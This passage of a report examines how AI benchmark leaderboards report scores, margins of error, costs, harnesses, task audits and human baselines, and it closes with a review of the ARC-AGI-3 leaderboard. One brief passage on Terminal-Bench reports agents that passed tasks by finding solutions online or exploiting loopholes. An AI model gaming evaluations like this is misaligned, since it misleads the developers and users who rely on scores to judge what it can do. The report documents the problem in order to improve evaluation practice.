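To judge KEAR's half-point lead over people, a reader has to look up how many networks voted, how many people voted and how many questions each side answered. A leaderboard could show these facts beside the score. Several already publish such details, although few publish all of them.

### Separate columns for separate measurements

The cheapest repair is to give each split its own column and to keep ensembles apart from single models. Some of the published CommonsenseQA scores would then look like this:

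| System | Development, one network (%) | Hidden test, one network (%) | Hidden test, ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEAR | 91.2 | 86.1 | 89.4 |
| DEKCOR | 84.7 | 80.7 | 83.3 |
| RoBERTa | 78.5 | 72.1 | 72.5 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned | 73.0 | – | – |

HyperAI's single "Accuracy" column mixes figures from all three of these columns. The empty cells here show that GPT-3 and RoBERTa have only development scores in common.

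The organisers of ARC-AGI-3, the set of games described earlier, go further and keep public-set scores off their official leaderboard. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that they released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show that such scores are weak evidence. Self-reported results go on a separate page, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

A leaderboard should also report results over repeated attempts in separate columns. In July 2026 Snorkel AI (2026) added pass@3 and pass^3 to a software-engineering leaderboard that already reported pass@1. A model passes a task under pass@3 if at least one of three attempts succeeds, and under pass^3 only if all three do. If a model solves a task in 60% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing is 60% under pass@1, 94% under pass@3 and 22% under pass^3. Someone who needs the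 agent to work unattended would look at pass^3.

Snorkel AI also reports the average cost of a model's output per task. MiniMax M3 solved 21.1% of tasks at $0.09 each, Kimi K3 20.2% at $0.84, and Claude Opus 4.7 18.1% at $2.53. The three solve rates are close, but the most expensive model costs about 28 times as much as the cheapest. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* plots accuracy against cost and draws a line through the systems with the best trade-off.

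For agents, the table should also name the harness, which is the software that passes information between the model and its task, and give the time limit per task. *Benchmarks as Software* studied Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, and found that switching harnesses while keeping the same OpenAI model lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. Allowing more time per task closed the gap, so the slower harness had mostly been running out of time.

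### Runs and margins of error

A leaderboard should report each score with the number of runs, their average and their spread. SWE-rebench, a leaderboard for software agents, also warns against reporting only the best run. For systems that developers train themselves, the number of training trials matters too, and expected validation performance is one way to report its effect.

Terminal-Bench asks for five trials of each task and prints a margin beside every score. These were the first four rows of its version 2.1 leaderboard in July 2026:

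| Rank | Accuracy (%) | Date of entry | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8 ± 1.2 | 7 June | $552.67 |
| 2 | 83.1 ± 1.1 | 1 May | $2,059.19 |
| 3 | 80.4 ± 1.2 | 5 June | $438.64 |
| 4 | 79.3 ± 1.5 | 9 July | $134.09 |

A margin is useful only if readers know what it represents. Snorkel AI's *Open Benchmarks Grants* lists what appears to be the same 1 May entry at 83.4 ± 2.2, twice the ± 1.1 in the other table. The most likely explanation is that ± 1.1 is the standard error and ± 2.2 is a 95% range, since 1.96 × 1.1 is about 2.2.

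On that reading, neither margin includes the chance variation from which tasks are in the test. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, so five trials of each make 445 trials. Even if every trial were as informative as a new task, the standard error of an 83.1% score would be √(0.831 × 0.169/445), or 1.8 points. Repeated trials of the same task are less informative, so the actual error is larger. If 1.1 points is the error from reruns alone, the earlier formula for repeated runs gives a full standard error of about 3.3 points.

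The printed margins therefore show how much a score might change if the agent ran again on the same 89 tasks. By that measure, the first two entries are indistinguishable, and the first leads the fourth by 2.3 standard errors. A paired test is needed to judge whether that lead would hold on other tasks, and it requires each system's result on each task. Princeton HAL displays such results in a grid showing how often each agent solved each task across its reruns. With per-task results, organisers could also print rank intervals or tiers instead of single ranks.

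Princeton HAL's error bars extend from the lowest run to the highest. This range is easy to understand, but unlike a standard deviation, it tends to widen as runs are added, so an agent with ten runs looks less stable than an equally stable agent with two.

### Fresh questions and checked answers

A leaderboard should state how often a team may submit and how much it learns from each score. CommonsenseQA requires a two-week wait between submissions, and the Ladder limits what teams learn by reporting only clear improvements. Renewing the questions also helps, because a model cannot have memorised tasks written after its training ended. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated pipeline that keeps extracting new tasks from software projects on GitHub. But scores on this month's tasks and last year's are not comparable if the difficulty has changed, so a renewed leaderboard needs a column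 for the period each score's tasks come from.

The reference answers need an audit with published results. *Benchmarks as Software* found faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Some depended on outside software that had since changed, some gave too little time or computing power for a valid solution to finish, and some had instructions that did not match the tests. The organisers repaired all 28 for version 2.1 and, according to Terminal-Bench (2026), published a task-by-task breakdown of the problems.

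Across 19 agents, the repairs raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed their ranking. The rank correlation between the old and new versions was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. The audit mattered most to readers who wanted to know how much of this work agents can do.

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro but, as Ganhotra points out, published its findings without labels for the individual tasks, so nobody else can rescore a model on the sound ones. Ganhotra proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include the audit's results, any requirements that the tests depend on but the instructions omit, checks for leaked questions, and a second score on the cleaner subset. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without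 disclosing what the test contained or how it was vetted.

A leaderboard should do more than describe a benchmark's original quality checks, because flawed tasks can pass them. Three software developers from a pool of 93 reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified, yet Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates an error rate of 5–10%. OpenAI's later audit found flaws in about 16% of the tasks, though OpenAI may have counted some things as flaws that Epoch AI did not.

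Agents can also pass a sound task without solving it, for instance by finding the solution on the internet. After several such cases, Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* required a full log for every passing trial. A trial in which the agent exploited a loophole now scores zero.

### What to report about people

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, drew up a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines, and used it to review 115 published ones. They concluded that current methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and models reliably. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites their work on two common faults: samples of people too small for a precise score, and claims that a model is "above human average" without defining the people's level of expertise.

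STREAM, published in August 2025 after consultation with 23 experts, turns these concerns into specific requirements for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. For each item it sets a minimum and a higher standard for full credit. A report with a human baseline should give:

- the number of people and their qualifications, and for full credit how the testers recruited them;
- a summary of their scores, and for full credit its uncertainty and any differences between their test and the model's;
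- the time and resources they had, and for full credit what motivated them and how long a typical question took.

Under STREAM, a report without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. Reports should also state the uncertainty of the model's score, the number of runs, and how the makers wrote and checked the answer key. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test could earn full credit if its makers described it completely.

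### How far practice follows

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three company reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time. All three predate STREAM, so the companies could not have followed it.

Between them, the three reports met 16 of 23 criteria at least in part, eight of them fully. None met the other seven, which include giving an example question and full details of how the testers had prompted the model. Individual tests met far fewer criteria. The best-documented test in OpenAI's o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part, compared with 11 of 23 for the best in Anthropic's Claude 4 report and 5 of 19 for the best in Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report.

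The companies often left out different information. For example, all three used versions of the same virology test, but Google gave confidence intervals for its scores and no human baseline, while the other two gave a human baseline but no labelled intervals. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's chart, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. However, the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, in which they had to identify every correct option instead of just one.

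That difference in format can also hide progress between models. o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the easier version, but o3 scored 44% on the harder one and o1 scored 35%.

All three researchers also helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that other people might grade some items differently. They sent their judgements to the companies for comment before publishing. Three reports can't represent the whole industry. The researchers also have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time.

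Academic conferences enforce disclosure through checklists that authors complete when they submit a paper. Dhar and colleagues sorted the concerns in 257 papers about evaluation into 22 types and looked for each type in the checklists of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The ACL checklist covers eight types, and the NeurIPS checklist covers six of those eight. Neither has an item targeting any of the other 14.

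Both checklists have items on data splits and statistical uncertainty, and ACL's also discourages tuning on held-out data. Neither has an item on leaderboard practices, whether the reference answers are valid, or whether a test is large enough to detect the claimed difference. Their items on human participants cover instructions and pay, which are only part of what STREAM covers. Dhar and colleagues counted an item even if it addressed just one part of a concern, so these numbers may overstate coverage.

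### Costs and objections

Repeated runs can be expensive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists twelve runs of one model, at six levels of reasoning with each of two harnesses, which together cost about $358,500. Running each five times would have cost about $1.8 million. A nonprofit organiser can't do that for every model, but it could repeat only the run behind each headline score. For Astra's two headline scores, that would add about $45,000. Organisers can use the results they already have to calculate the part of the error that comes from the choice of questions.

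A longer table also shows who is first less simply than a single number does, and a company can quote whichever column suits it. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness used for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing a long conversation. The opening of OpenAI's launch post gives only the 99.9%. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scores came from different test conditions.

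Separate columns let a journalist show what was wrong with that comparison, although they did not prevent it. Organisers can keep the headline simple by choosing one column in advance to rank entries, preferably the one with the most equal conditions, and still reporting the others for readers who need them.

Outsiders cannot check whether the questions in a private test are fair. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two models that each solve half of all possible tasks. If the curator keeps only tasks that the first model solves and the second fails, the first will score far higher even though both solve the same share of all tasks, and nobody without access to the questions could detect the selection.

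Wohnig and colleagues propose keeping questions secret only for a time. The organisers would replace some of them each round and publish the retired ones for inspection. Before each test, the organisers would publish a digital fingerprint of the questions and answers so others could later confirm that nobody had altered them. The researchers have built a prototype, but they acknowledge that writing secret questions and supervising the tests takes more work than releasing a fixed set once.

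Some details, such as questions about making biological weapons, are too dangerous to publish. STREAM proposes showing them to an independent body, for example a government safety institute, which would vouch for them in the report.

### The ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, item by item

The official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard is a good case for testing this list because the nonprofit that runs it, the ARC Prize Foundation, publishes its rules in detail. The table draws on ARC Prize's testing policy, the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, and the Astra results of September 2026.

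| Item | Met? | What the organisers publish |
|---|---|---|
| Split named | Yes | Official scores come from 55 semi-private games |
| System types kept apart | Yes | Each result carries the name of its harness |
| Cost | Yes | Retail price of each run |
| Runs, average and spread | In part | One run per setting, with no average or spread |
| Intervals or tiers | No | Astra's scores have no margin of error |
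| Limited submissions | In part | The organisers choose what to test, but give no maximum number of tests per company |
| Private or renewed test | Yes | Hidden games, and a new benchmark version roughly every year |
| Audit of the tasks | In part | Automated checks, and at least two people solved every game |
| Human baseline | In part | Recruitment, pay, time limits and scoring rule, but no uncertainty |

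The missing margin of error matters most when the difference between scores is small. Each game's score lies between 0 and 100%, so the standard error of a 62.7% average over 55 games is at most 6.5 points. Astra's 37-point gain from changing the harness is far too large to be luck. With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and only 17.5% with a little, but one run of each isn't enough to tell whether low reasoning really hurts or the difference is luck.

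ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, but each of Astra's twelve runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791. In March 2026 the organisers described the public games as easier than the hidden ones, but their current policy contradicts this, describing the public games as harder than the semi-private set.

ARC Prize treats a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores as a sign of a possible leak. That makes sense when public scores are higher, because leaked semi-private games would raise the lower score. But if semi-private scores are normally higher, as the policy now expects, a leak would widen the gap.

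The human baseline is unusually well documented. ARC Prize recruited members of the public in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions, with at most 30 minutes per game. It paid them about $130, plus $5 for each game they solved. The organisers excluded sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort, and published 342 step-by-step recordings of play on the public games.

The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and there can be very few of them. Only two of the 12 people who tried the public game sp80 finished it, so the baseline for its last level comes from two people. Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. Because the baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck, it is harder to beat than the typical participant would be.
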